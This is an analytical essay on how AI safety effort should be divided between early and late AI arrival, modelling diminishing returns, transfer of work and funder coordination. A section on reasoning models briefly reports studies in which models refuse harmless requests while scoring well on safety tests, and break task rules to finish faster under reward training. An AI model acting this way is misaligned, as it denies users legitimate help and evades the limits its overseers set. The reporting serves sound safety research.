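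If a field could recognise success and has not seen it, the problem requires more effort than the field has put in so far. In the example with 100,000 as the upper limit, someone who has put in 1,000 person-years without success can rule out half of the possibilities. The chance that the next person-year solves the problem is then 0.022%, twice the planner's initial estimate for that person-year. Returns are again logarithmic over the remaining range. Someone who does not know even the upper limit gets a similar answer from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds is a constant divided by *z*.

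### Where the logarithm fails

The formula covers only efforts between *x* and *y*, and work below *x* achieves nothing. For two equally likely worlds with the same range of possible difficulties, an even split beats concentrating once the budget exceeds four times *x*. If *x* is 10 person-years, that threshold is 40 person-years. When the difficulty is unknown, the case for concentrating therefore applies only to fields that are small compared with the easiest version of the problem.

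Everybody can see in advance that some problems take a large minimum amount of resources to solve. In early 2020, nobody knew how hard a COVID vaccine would be to find, but raising the money for it from $1 million to $2 million would not have vaccinated billions of people. Inspecting every large data centre in two countries would also take a large minimum amount. If a task combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of resources, the chance of success is zero up to 1,000 units and may rise quickly just beyond that.

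Knowing an upper limit on the effort a problem requires also changes how returns diminish. If a slow, repetitive method would certainly work with 100,000 units of effort, and researchers are looking for a faster one, returns are roughly logarithmic until shortly before 100,000 units, where the chance of success jumps to 100%.

Other work consists of repeating a known task, such as proofreading a long book. Each page takes about as much effort as the last, so returns are linear until the job is finished, and α is 1. Running an established safety test on every new AI model is probably closer to proofreading than to fusion research. A single value of α is therefore unlikely to fit all AI safety work.

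### A field of many problems

A whole field can have logarithmic returns even if its members know exactly how hard each problem is. Suppose it contains ten problems that take 1 unit of effort each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100, all equally useful to solve. The easiest ten take 10 units in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000, so each roughly tenfold increase in total effort adds the same benefit.

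Cotton-Barratt shows that this holds approximately when the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude, their benefits have little to do with their difficulties, and no single discovery is far more valuable than the others. The result is much the same whether researchers take the easiest problems first or the ones with the most benefit relative to their difficulty.

Researchers who can't tell easy problems from hard ones may work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt modelled this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally useful problems, each 5% harder than the one before. The marginal value of effort fell by a factor of 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

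If returns are *z*^α, each doubling of effort divides the marginal return by 2^(1−α), so a factor of 1.4 corresponds to an α of about 0.5 and a factor of 1.9 to about 0.07. The two factors differ because 2,000 units solve 81 of the 100 problems and the field then concentrates on the remaining 19, while most problems in the larger set are still open.

Cotton-Barratt doubted that real fields behave like the smaller set. The classification of finite simple groups, a finite mathematical project, may have, but work in most fields raises more questions than it answers. The logarithm also fits poorly near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety may still be near its beginning.

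A funder can also estimate how fast returns diminish from how quickly good opportunities run out. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* works out the connection for a funder who takes the best opportunities first. Returns are logarithmic if opportunities at least ten times as good as a given standard can absorb a tenth as much money as all those that meet it. Open Philanthropy's α of 0.625 for GiveWell implies that they can absorb only about 1/460 as much. When outstanding opportunities are that scarce, the first dollars have less of an advantage over later ones, so returns diminish more slowly.

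In a reply to the essay, Cotton-Barratt favours the logarithm for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs, but says opportunities to fund research may follow the other pattern. There could be a lot of mediocre research to fund, especially if a funder advertises. Where other donors have already funded the best opportunities, the best of those left may all be about equally good, which would push α towards 1 for the next donor.

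Open Philanthropy has also said that it treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. This adds little evidence, because the model Open Philanthropy cites is Cotton-Barratt's.

### From money to research to good outcomes

Estimates of curvature often describe different curves. One relates a year's spending to that year's research. Another relates all the research that exists when AI arrives to the chance of a good outcome. A third relates that chance to value, and is a straight line for anyone who maximises expected value, since going from 10% to 11% is worth as much as going from 50% to 51%. It bends only if some outcomes lie between success and failure, a possibility that Cook and Corlouer mention but leave out of their model.

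Their model raises each year's spending to a power before adding it to the stock of research or influence. For research the power is 0.3, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to 0.6, so doubling a year's spending yields 23% more research. For influence over AI developers it is 0.2, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.5, so doubling yields 15% more influence. Cook expected returns to diminish faster for influence because the options differ so much in price. A community builder might cost $100,000 a year, while buying a stake in an AI company to influence its decisions might cost $100 million.

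These numbers are Cook's alone, and Corlouer does not necessarily endorse them. Cook reports spending "at least five minutes thinking about each" input to the model, and sometimes only five. The essay lists some data that could improve the research figure, such as journal citations or reader scores for posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, but uses none of them.

If the research done in a year is proportional to that year's spending raised to a power *s*, the yearly exponent, and the chance of success is proportional to accumulated research raised to a power *b*, then doubling the spending in every year multiplies research by 2^*s* and the chance of success by 2^(*s* × *b*). The α that a planner needs is therefore *s* × *b*. If *s* is 0.3, α is 0.3 when the chance of success is proportional to research and 0.15 when it is proportional to the square root of research.

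Therefore, α cannot exceed the yearly exponent unless success rises faster than research. Success rises faster in the lower half of an S-curve, but with an *s* of 0.3, it would have to grow faster than research to the power 3.3 for returns to money to be increasing.

### Squeezing work into fewer years

When the yearly exponent *s* is low, spending the same amount over fewer years yields much less research. With *s* at 0.3, 10 units spread evenly over ten years yield 10 units of research, one per year, while 10 units spread evenly over two years yield 2 × 5^0.3, or about 3.2. The table shows how much this loss depends on *s*.

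| Yearly exponent | Research from 10 units over ten years | Research from 10 units over two years | Spending needed to produce 10 units of research in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 | about 20 million |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3.2 | 427 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 5.3 | 29 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At a value of 0.1, no amount of money can make up for lost time. Even at Cook's central guess, a funder would have to spend 43 times as much to get ten years of research done in two.

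Returns to work on early arrival therefore diminish faster. If 10 units are spread over two years, one more unit adds about a third as much research as it would if they were spread over ten years. But whether early arrival should get less money depends on how success varies with the amount of research.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with two years to prepare and the other with ten, and *s* is 0.3 in both. If success rises linearly with research, the best plan spends the same amount per year on each world, so the early one gets a sixth of the total. If success rises with the square root of research, the early world's share is 34%. If success rises with the logarithm of research, its share is half. With logarithmic returns and an equal split, an extra unit of money buys less research in the early world, but the stock of research there is smaller by the same factor, so the extra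 money raises success by the same amount in both worlds.

The argument that early AI arrival deserves extra effort because it is neglected is right when research output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. When additional researchers mostly get in each other's way, there is still a shortage of research, but extra money does less to relieve it.

Working quickly becomes much more expensive when a good outcome requires a minimum amount of research. If the minimum is 5 units, ten years of work can produce them for about 1 unit of money, while two years of work needs 42. A field with 20 units of money should then ignore the possibility that AI arrives early, however likely it is, unless past research has already produced some of the 5 units.

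Cook and Corlouer assume that returns diminish even faster once everyone knows that AI is about to arrive. For the last half-year they set the yearly exponent for research at 0.05, so doubling the spending would add less than 4%. Few people would have access to the systems that matter by then, and much of the work would have to be done in sequence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same limit for research in general, where past some point extra researchers have almost nothing useful to do until experiments finish.

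### What the measurements show

Economists call the waste from many people working at once "stepping on toes". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes it to duplicated work, which means that doubling research less than doubles the rate of progress. Economists have probably studied this effect more than any other part of the returns curve, and their estimates are low. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined earlier studies of how new knowledge responds to research and development, and found an average yearly exponent of about 0.2. It also found some publication bias, and higher values in studies that counted workers. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older studies, many based on patents, with estimates from 0.10 to 0.56.

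Software offers better data. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record every test they run. They compared the number of tests per day with the program's efficiency, meaning how little computing it needs to play at a given level. They estimated a yearly exponent of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. Developers may test more when progress looks promising, which would distort the estimate, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this.

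*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, rounds the chess figure to 0.4 and multiplies it by 0.35 because extra money does not buy proportionally more labour. This gives 0.14 for money spent on AI software research. For a funder who could hire any number of AI systems, the 0.35 multiplier might not apply, leaving a figure nearer 0.4.

AI workers would still duplicate each other's work. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), an experiment with AI agents that write research papers, three automated laboratories working in parallel cost about $280, compared with $92 for one working alone. The three laboratories reached given levels of performance sooner, but used more computing for the same progress because some of their work was redundant.

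Some forecasters assume much less duplication. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* uses 0.7 for labour at an AI company, so that twice the staff counts as 1.6 times the labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75 for the number of researchers in the whole economy. Both figures are assumed inputs to a calculation, not measurements.

Research can also become harder as a field advances. The standard model, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, combines this with duplication:

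growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^*s* ÷ (level of technology)^β

Here β measures how quickly progress gets harder. Over the long run, doubling effort in every year multiplies the level of technology by 2^*r*, where *r* = *s* ÷ β. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that β was 3.1 for the American economy, assuming no duplication, which makes *r* about 0.32. On this estimate, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about a quarter.

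Erdil and colleagues re-analysed those data and estimated *r* at about 0.25, but found the data too weak to show that the chosen measure of research affects productivity at all. Research and productivity both rise so smoothly that more than sixty years of figures give about as much information for separating *s* from β as three independent observations would. This strengthened an earlier criticism by Guzey and colleagues, who argued that the findings change under other reasonable measures of research.

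*r* is much higher for chess software, at 0.83. The central estimates for computer vision and three other areas of software range from 1.1 to 3.5, but each depends on a single figure for long-run progress and on assumptions about the rest. An *r* above 1 would mean that doubling effort more than doubles efficiency.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put *r* at about 1 for AI research. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort, and both quantities have roughly tripled each year. The method is fragile. For Stockfish, the same division gives 2.4, nearly three times what Erdil and colleagues found with a fuller model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise *r* to 2.1. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going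 to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than they assumed, which would lower *r*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that such estimates cover only the efficiency of training AI systems and rely on poor proxies for labour.

The value of α depends on the outcome a planner cares about, which is rarely efficiency, so these results don't make returns to AI research linear in the sense that matters for dividing effort. Chess players care about winning, which they measure in rating points, and a given percentage gain in efficiency adds the same number of points at any level. Doubling the testing effort in every year would eventually multiply Stockfish's efficiency by 1.8 and add about 82 points, whether the effort started small or large. The same data therefore give an exponent of 0.83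 for efficiency but logarithmic returns for playing strength.

Returns to drug development look logarithmic too. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year while spending grew. If total approvals rise with the logarithm of total spending, and spending grows by a steady percentage each year, yearly approvals stay constant. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cites data on drug approvals, manufacturing costs and the history of research as support.

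The fit may be partly accidental, because Scannell attributes much of the decline to other causes. Cheap generic versions of old drugs make it harder for new ones to compete, so companies turn to diseases that earlier research failed to treat. They have also given up some productive methods, such as experimenting on patients as freely as doctors did in the 1950s. Approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, partly because companies now develop more drugs for rare diseases. As in drug research, early successes in AI safety could leave only the problems that the field's methods handle badly.

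### Where AI safety probably lies

None of these estimates measures AI safety work. The table sets them beside each other on the α scale, with what each one relates.

| Estimate | What it relates | Exponent | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt | Total effort to chance of success | 0 (logarithmic) | Theory |
| *GATE* | Money to AI software research | 0.14 | Chess data and an assumption about hiring |
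| Sequeira and Neves | Research effort to new knowledge | 0.2 | Average of many studies |
| Cook and Corlouer, influence | A year's money to influence | 0.2 | Guess |
| Cook and Corlouer, research | A year's money to research | 0.3 | Guess |
| Erdil and colleagues, US economy | Long-run effort to productivity | 0.25 | Weak data |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Tests to rate of progress | 0.39 | Good data on one program |
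| Open Philanthropy on GiveWell | Money to good done | 0.625 | Funder's model |
| *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* | Labour to effective labour | 0.7 | Assumption |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Researchers to rate of progress | 0.75 | Assumption |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Long-run effort to efficiency | 0.83 | Good data on one program |
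| Cunningham and colleagues | Long-run effort to AI efficiency | 1 | Ratio of two growth rates |

For research aimed at one arrival date, the rows that hold time fixed are the most relevant, because the date limits how long the work can go on. The measured values in those rows lie between about 0.1 and 0.6, mostly in the lower half of that range. Since the step from research to a good outcome probably has diminishing returns too, an α between 0 and 0.4 is a reasonable working range for safety research. In that range, dividing effort between early and late arrival does much better than concentrating it on one. An α of 0.9, at which the division hardly matters, would require research output to grow almost in proportion to the number of people working at once, and success to grow almost in proportion to research output.

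The main reason to use a higher figure is that the measurements come from large, mature fields, whereas a few hundred or few thousand people spread over many neglected topics may seldom duplicate each other's work. Repetitive tasks, such as running known tests, also justify a higher figure, and the GiveWell estimate shows that a funder with many similar opportunities can face fairly linear returns. A planner who thinks most of the remaining work is of this kind could defend 0.6 or 0.7, although there is little evidence for applying such numbers to research.

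Surveys could be an inexpensive way to get better estimates. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Researchers could ask the heads of safety teams the same questions. An estimate that doubling both would produce 25% more progress implies an exponent of about 0.3, and an estimate of 60% implies about 0.7.

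Grant-makers could supply another estimate of α, because with returns of *z*^α the marginal return divided by the average return is exactly α. If a funder judges its last grants to be 40% as good as its average grant, that implies an α of 0.4. Such judgements are easily biased, since managers usually want larger teams and funders may look harder at the grants they nearly refused. But even a rough estimate could be enough to tell an α of 0.3 from one of 0.9.

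## Whether work for one arrival date helps in another or can wait

A low α is a reason to divide effort between arrival dates only if work aimed at one date does little for the others. The allocation model assumes it does nothing for them. In practice, a test for whether AI systems lie, written with 2028 in mind, may still be useful in 2040. Some work on late arrival can also wait, while work on early arrival has to happen now. Both are reasons to put more of today's effort into early arrival, though some kinds of work do not carry over and cannot wait.

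### Adding transfer to the model

This model has two worlds, early and late, with logarithmic returns in each. Here *s* is redefined as the early world's share of the two weights, and *t* as the transfer, the fraction of early-directed work that also counts in the late world. For now, late-directed work counts only in the late world.

If the field puts a share *x* of its effort into early arrival, the late world gets the remaining 1 − *x* plus the transferred *t* × *x*, which add up to 1 − (1 − *t*)*x*. The field should choose *x* to maximise

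*s* ln *x* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − (1 − *t*)*x*).

At the best split, a little more early work gains the early world as much as it costs the late one:

*s*/*x* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*) ÷ (1 − (1 − *t*)*x*)

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *s*/(1 − *t*), or 1 if that is more than 1.

Moving one person from late to early work takes only 1 − *t* of a person's work from the late world, so the field can do more early work. The late world's total stays at 1 − *s*, the same as without transfer, until *t* reaches 1 − *s*. From then on, the by-products of early work provide all the work the late world should get, and nobody should work on late arrival directly.

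| Early world's share of the weights | No transfer | *t* = 0.1 | *t* = 0.3 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 22% | 29% | 40% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ord puts the chance of AI within five years at one in five, which would place him in the top row if the two worlds were equally tractable. Putting all effort into work for early arrival would then make sense only if transfer were at least 0.8. For someone who weights the worlds equally, the threshold is 0.5. If returns diminish a little more slowly than the logarithm, with α at 0.4, a transfer of 0.3 raises that person's early share to 80%, and full concentration becomes best at a transfer of 0.41.

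The best split depends mostly on how much better work carries over in one direction than in the other. If a fraction *u* of late-directed work also counts in the early world, the best early share falls by (1 − *s*)*u*/(1 − *u*). With equal weights and *t* = 0.3, a *u* of 0.1 lowers the early share from 71% to 66%, and a *u* of 0.3 brings it back to 50%.

Work for early arrival can also set back work for late arrival, because the field may lose credibility if it warns of early AI and AI fails to arrive. If each unit of early work cancels a fifth of a unit of late work in this way, the best share for early work drops from 50% to 42%.

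The formula exaggerates the case for concentrating on early arrival when early-directed work helps with only some of the late world's problems. Suppose the late world has two equally important problems, and early-directed work counts in full towards one and not at all towards the other. The average transfer is 0.5, so with equal weights on early and late arrival the formula would put all effort into early arrival. The right share for early arrival is 75%, because only late-directed work helps with the second problem.

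### How long work stays useful

Greenblatt argues for focusing on early arrival partly because he expects work aimed at it to carry over better than work aimed at late arrival, but he gives no figure. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to do little harm if AI comes late. Forethought agrees that researchers trained through this work could turn to other problems, but adds that some work aimed at late arrival can't be put off without a loss.

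Cook and Corlouer give figures, though these are Cook's quick guesses. Cook guessed that between 1% and 30% of the research on large language models that existed in 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. They then assumed that safety research as a whole loses about 3% of its value a year, which would leave 43% by 2050. That is above the top of the range, perhaps because some safety research isn't about language models. They also seem to have miscounted, since they spread the loss over 38 years when 2022 to 2050 is 28. Over 28 years, the range implies a loss of about 4% to 15% a year.

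Influence over AI developers fades much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, because companies lose their lead and new ones appear. The table shows how much remains at these rates after different gaps between the early and late dates.

| Kind of work | After 5 years | After 10 | After 15 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety research, losing 3% a year | 86% | 74% | 64% | 55% |
| Language model research, if 30% is useful in 2050 | 81% | 65% | 52% | 42% |
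| Language model research, if 1% is useful in 2050 | 44% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| Influence over AI developers | 29% | 8% | 2% | 1% |

These percentages equal *t* only if work aimed at late arrival keeps all its value until it is needed. That work probably loses value over time too, which would make the real transfer somewhat higher than the percentages.

For language model research and a gap of fifteen years, *t* is somewhere between about 0.1 and 0.5. With equal weights, the best early share is then between 56% and 100%. A field that puts 70% into early arrival would need at most 5% more effort to match the best split for any *t* in that range. An even split could require 15% more. Putting everything into early arrival could require 67% more, because the late world would get only the work that carries over.

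### Late arrival and a change of method

Today's research will stay useful longer if companies keep building AI the way they do now. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the leading companies won't risk a new approach while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stalled, they would spend a few confused months trying ideas that already exist and then continue scaling up.

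However, one of the likelier reasons for AI to arrive late is that the current approach runs out. So a planner needs the transfer expected *if AI arrives late*, which may be much lower than the transfer expected overall. Suppose language model research keeps 60% of its value if the current approach lasts until AI arrives and 10% if it doesn't. Someone who gives the approach a 70% chance of lasting would put *t* at 0.45. But if that chance is only 30% when AI arrives after 2040, the planner should use 0.25, and with equal weights the early share drops from 91% to 67%. If AI instead arrives late because governments slowed it down, today's methods might last longer.

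Some safety research should stay useful even if later AIs are designed differently. A test that measures only an AI's behaviour can run on any system that accepts the same inputs, although a test that reliably catches flattery in a language model may predict little about a system that learns differently. Methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning, by contrast, are useless if the next kind of AI doesn't write its reasoning down. Today's models could also help people build and monitor their successors, in which case making today's models trustworthy would help later, however different the successors are.

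### What happened when companies began to train reasoning models

A recent change in training gives some idea of how quickly safety methods become outdated. Companies used to make chatbots safe mainly by training them on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or on people's preferences between answers. They then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

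The effects of companies' earlier safety training did not reliably last through the extra training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes how training for reasoning can erode a model's safeguards and how restoring them can reduce its reasoning ability, a trade-off researchers call the safety tax. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that earlier safety training can make a model more or less misaligned under later reinforcement learning, depending on how the tasks are designed.

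Researchers kept some of the old methods for reasoning models and changed others. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), much of the early work on these models dropped preference-based methods and used only supervised fine-tuning. The training examples were new, because they now included careful reasoning about why a request was harmful. Three months later, *Beyond SFT* (2025) reported that supervised fine-tuning gave unstable safety gains, weakened reasoning and generalised poorly from one model to another. Reinforcement learning did better on both safety and reasoning, and it brought back an older tool, the reward models that companies already used to grade chatbot answers.

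*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) found that models trained with the newer methods get nearly perfect scores on standard safety tests, yet remain fragile and often refuse harmless requests. So a good score on an old test can be misleading after the training method changes.

The most encouraging result is in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), where researchers gave models tasks they could finish either within the rules or faster by breaking them. Where training taught models to respect limits, that behaviour carried over to new tasks, to rewording and to changes in what the model was allowed to do. Training on task reward alone made existing violations more common and produced new ones, and violations also carried over to new tasks.

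Most of these papers measure whether safe behaviour survives further training, not whether research stays useful. Knowledge of how to make a safeguard can remain useful after the safeguard itself wears off. Judging by the record, specific methods seem to last a year or two, and the tools and questions behind them last longer. This fits a transfer in the middle of the range better than one near 0 or 1, but the change from chatbots to reasoning models was small, since both are language models. A truly new kind of AI would be a harder test.

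Lists of research projects show a similar turnover. The *Methodology* page of a 2025 review of technical AI safety describes a classification of about 70 research programmes that is specific to that year and will need changing. The reviewers replaced the previous year's main division, between controlling AI and understanding it, with one based on whether researchers look inside the model, and moved inactive programmes to a section called the Graveyard. This is weak evidence, since a new label doesn't make old work useless.

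### Doing early work now and late work later

Work aimed at early AI arrival can be the better choice today even if none of it helps with late arrival. People can prepare for early arrival only now, but they will have years to prepare for late arrival after the early date has passed. So the field should work on early arrival now and turn to late arrival if AI hasn't arrived by the early date. Delaney makes a related argument from option value that people who focus on early arrival can change course if AI arrives late, whereas those who focus on late arrival may have no time to change if it arrives early.

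The argument is strong for work that people can do just as well later. Suppose the field will do *F* times as much work between the early date and the late one as it does before the early date. If all the present work goes to early arrival, one more unit there adds *s*, in the units of the model. A unit of late-directed work that saves *g* units of later work adds (1 − *s*) × *g*/*F*. Late-directed work is therefore worth starting now only if

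*g* > *F* × *s*/(1 − *s*).

If early and late arrival get equal weight and there is five times as much work to come, an hour of work aimed at late arrival has to save more than five later hours. The threshold falls to 1.25 hours if early arrival gets a weight of one in five.

Ord discussed how large *g* might be in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. People see distant problems poorly, so they may work on the wrong risk, the wrong solution, or something that later tools would make easy. For research on a specific risk, Ord thought work done now could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as work done later, which would put *g* below 0.1. In that case, such research should wait even if early arrival is very unlikely.

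Ord thought the opposite could hold for work that increases what the field can do later, such as recruiting people or correcting its direction. Such work might be worth ten times as much if done early, and an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred later hours. Work with a *g* of 10 easily passes the test in both examples. With equal weights, *F* = 5 and *g* = 10, the best plan puts a quarter of present effort into this work. In practice the share could be lower, because recruitment gets harder once the most interested people have joined.

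Deferring work also depends on having researchers to do it later. If few appear unless someone attracts them, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model, *F* may be close to zero. Even narrow research may then be worth doing early, since, as Ord acknowledged, some of it helps to show that a risk is credible and attracts academics and donors.

Work that people must do in sequence is another exception. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that extra researchers help only as far as they can divide the work and combine the results. Suppose a theory needs four steps of three years each, and more staff can't shorten a step. A team that starts in January 2027 finishes in January 2039. A team that starts four years later finishes in January 2043, however much money the field has by then. If AI arrives between those two finish dates, the second team's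 work is too late.

How much research can't be sped up by adding staff is disputed. Ord compared such research to building a skyscraper storey by storey, but was less certain of this factor than of the others, since examples from business suggested delays of a couple of years at most. New theories in physics and mathematics have sometimes taken decades. Starting this work now need not take many people away from preparing for early arrival, because a task that more staff can't speed up needs only a small team. Putting it off would lose years that later funding couldn't recover.

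Influence gets more expensive as others compete for it, which could make it a third exception, but it also fades. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar spent on influence in 2022 bought 60% as much as in 2015, and that this would eventually fall to 2%. By 2035, influence bought in 2022 would have shrunk to about 4% of its original size. A dollar spent in 2035 would buy about 3% of what it bought in 2022 if prices had already reached their limit, and probably more because they may not have. Saved money also earns interest, so waiting is better for influence meant for 2035 unless buying early also brings in new supporters or leads to lasting laws.

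The argument for preparing for the nearest date first will also apply in 2030, when there will again be a near date that only people working then can prepare for and a distant one that seems able to wait. The field can safely keep postponing tasks that take a year or two, but if it keeps postponing a ten-year project, it will still not have started when fewer than ten years are left.

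## How the best split changes as the field grows

With logarithmic returns, the best split is the same for a field of a hundred people as for a field of ten thousand. In the three-world example, early arrival gets 45% of the effort, the middle 41% and late arrival 14%. Power curves also give shares that don't depend on the budget. Growth still affects what people should do next, because others have already spent effort, rarely in the best proportions, and a growing field will have done much more work by a late date than by an early one.

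### Adding to what others have done

In this example, the weights are still 0.50, 0.45 and 0.15, but other people already spend 60 person-years on the early world, 20 on the middle and 20 on the late. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next person-year in each world is the world's weight divided by the effort already there, which gives 0.0083 for the early world, 0.0225 for the middle and 0.0075 for the late. A newcomer should therefore start with the middle world, although the early one has the larger weight.

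The middle world has the highest marginal return until it reaches 54 person-years, when its return equals the early world's (0.45/54 = 0.50/60). The newcomer should therefore put the first 34 person-years into the middle world, then divide about 13 more between the middle and early worlds, keeping their marginal returns equal. After about 47 person-years in total, those returns have fallen to 0.0075, and the late world becomes worth adding to.

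| Newcomer's budget | To early | To middle | To late | Everyone's totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 60 / 30 / 20 |
| 34 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 60 / 54 / 20 |
| 47 | 7 | 40 | 0 | 67 / 60 / 20 |
| 100 | 31 | 62 | 7 | 91 / 82 / 27 |
| 1,000 | 440 | 430 | 130 | 500 / 450 / 150 |

A small actor can therefore be right to put all its effort into one world while believing that the field as a whole should divide its effort among several. Suppose a newcomer has 30 person-years to allocate. Copying the field's ideal proportions of 45/41/14 would gain 0.35 in the model's units, while putting everything into the middle world would gain 0.41. Putting everything into the early world, which has the largest weight, would gain only 0.20.

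Some small funders do specialise like this. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to donors from the funding platform Manifund, lists one fund that moves fast to fill time-sensitive gaps. Another, the Astralis Foundation, pays for safety work and international cooperation in Asia, including China. Forethought considers such work more useful if AI arrives late. Neither choice is strong evidence of when the funder expects AI to arrive, because each funder may simply be filling a gap.

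The best place for a newcomer's effort changes when other people move theirs. If someone else shifts 20 person-years from the early world to the middle, the others' totals become 40 in the early world, 40 in the middle and 20 in the late. A newcomer with 10 person-years should now put about 7 into the early world and 3 into the middle, instead of all 10 into the middle. If two newcomers with 34 person-years each arrive at once, unaware of each other, both will choose the middle world and together put too much into it. With logarithmic returns, they lose only about 4% of what they could have gained together, so some duplication is tolerable.

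### When several funders choose at once

Cook and Corlouer avoided this problem by assuming that one funder controls all the money for AI risk. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* similarly assumes that all donors jointly choose a spending rate once a decade. Cook has confirmed that Phil Trammell was the reader who found mistakes in Cook and Corlouer's model. Trammell, who has modelled how patient philanthropists should spread their giving over time, also objected to the assumption of a single funder.

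Trammell argued that a funder who controls only part of the budget has to account for how the other funders will respond, and that such games soon become too hard to solve as complications are added. Trammell had used a simple game and gave this as part of the reason for reaching different conclusions.

Cook called this a fair point. The model began as a tool for funding work against s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), where there was more or less one large funder. Cook guessed that treating funders as a single actor was still a good enough approximation for AI risk, because they share a goal and their work doesn't much change what AI companies do.

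Funders with a shared goal can still fail to coordinate if they disagree about when AI will arrive. Suppose AI arrives either early or late, and returns are logarithmic. Funder A thinks early arrival should get 70% of all effort, and funder B thinks it should get 30%. If each has 50 units, A sees B's 50 on late arrival and puts everything into early arrival, while B does the opposite. The total is split evenly, which neither wanted, and both wrongly appear to favor putting all effort into one scenario.

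Now suppose A has 20 units and B has 80, and B wants 30 of the combined 100 to go to early arrival. If A puts its 20 into early arrival, B adds 10 and spends 70 on late arrival. If A puts its 20 into late arrival, B puts 30 into early arrival and 50 into late. The totals are 30 and 70 either way. A's money makes the field larger but can't change the split unless A has more than 30 of the 100 units or persuades B. A small funder who disagrees with a large one therefore has a reason to look for projects that the large one cannot or will not fund.

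Funders may also give too little in total. Suppose two funders have 100 units each and care equally about safety and about a cause of their own, with logarithmic returns to both. If they planned together, each would give 50 to safety. If each decides alone, taking the other's gift as fixed, each gives about 33, because the other's money has already made safety less neglected. Work on early arrival is probably the most underfunded as a result, since a funder who waits to see what others give may run out of time.

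The single-funder assumption depends on how concentrated funding is. Manifund's table of funders adds up to about $0.57 billion given to AI safety in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%, but some of the other funders aren't independent of it. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its two main backers, is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

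The largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, with an estimated $250 million. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, which makes it harder to treat funders and AI companies as separate parties. Cook's approximation fits 2026 less well than it fit 2025.

A funder with more than half of the money needs a mixed allocation of its own, and Coefficient Giving has one. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a team that plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years, while the organisation's other AI teams hedge across arrival dates. The organisation also says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. If so, it can't fully offset what smaller funders do, because a grant from someone else frees some of a grant-maker's hours but not necessarily money that would then go to a different arrival date.

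### How large the field is

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the best available count of people in the field and updates an earlier estimate by the same author. It estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time in the field in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022 there were about 400, of whom 300 were technical.

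The count adds up guesses of each organisation's full-time staff, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. For example, it includes 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute and 50 at the European AI Office. It leaves out people who work on safety part-time, and much of the research in universities and in China. A reader noticed that the estimates for past years rose whenever the list was updated, and suggested that the current total might be 50–100% too low.

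Other evidence suggests that the count is too low. It has 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that AI companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson meant that this was alarmingly few, but such a flight can carry a few hundred people. Of 954 safety papers that two leading machine-learning conferences accepted in 2026, only about 150 have a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder.

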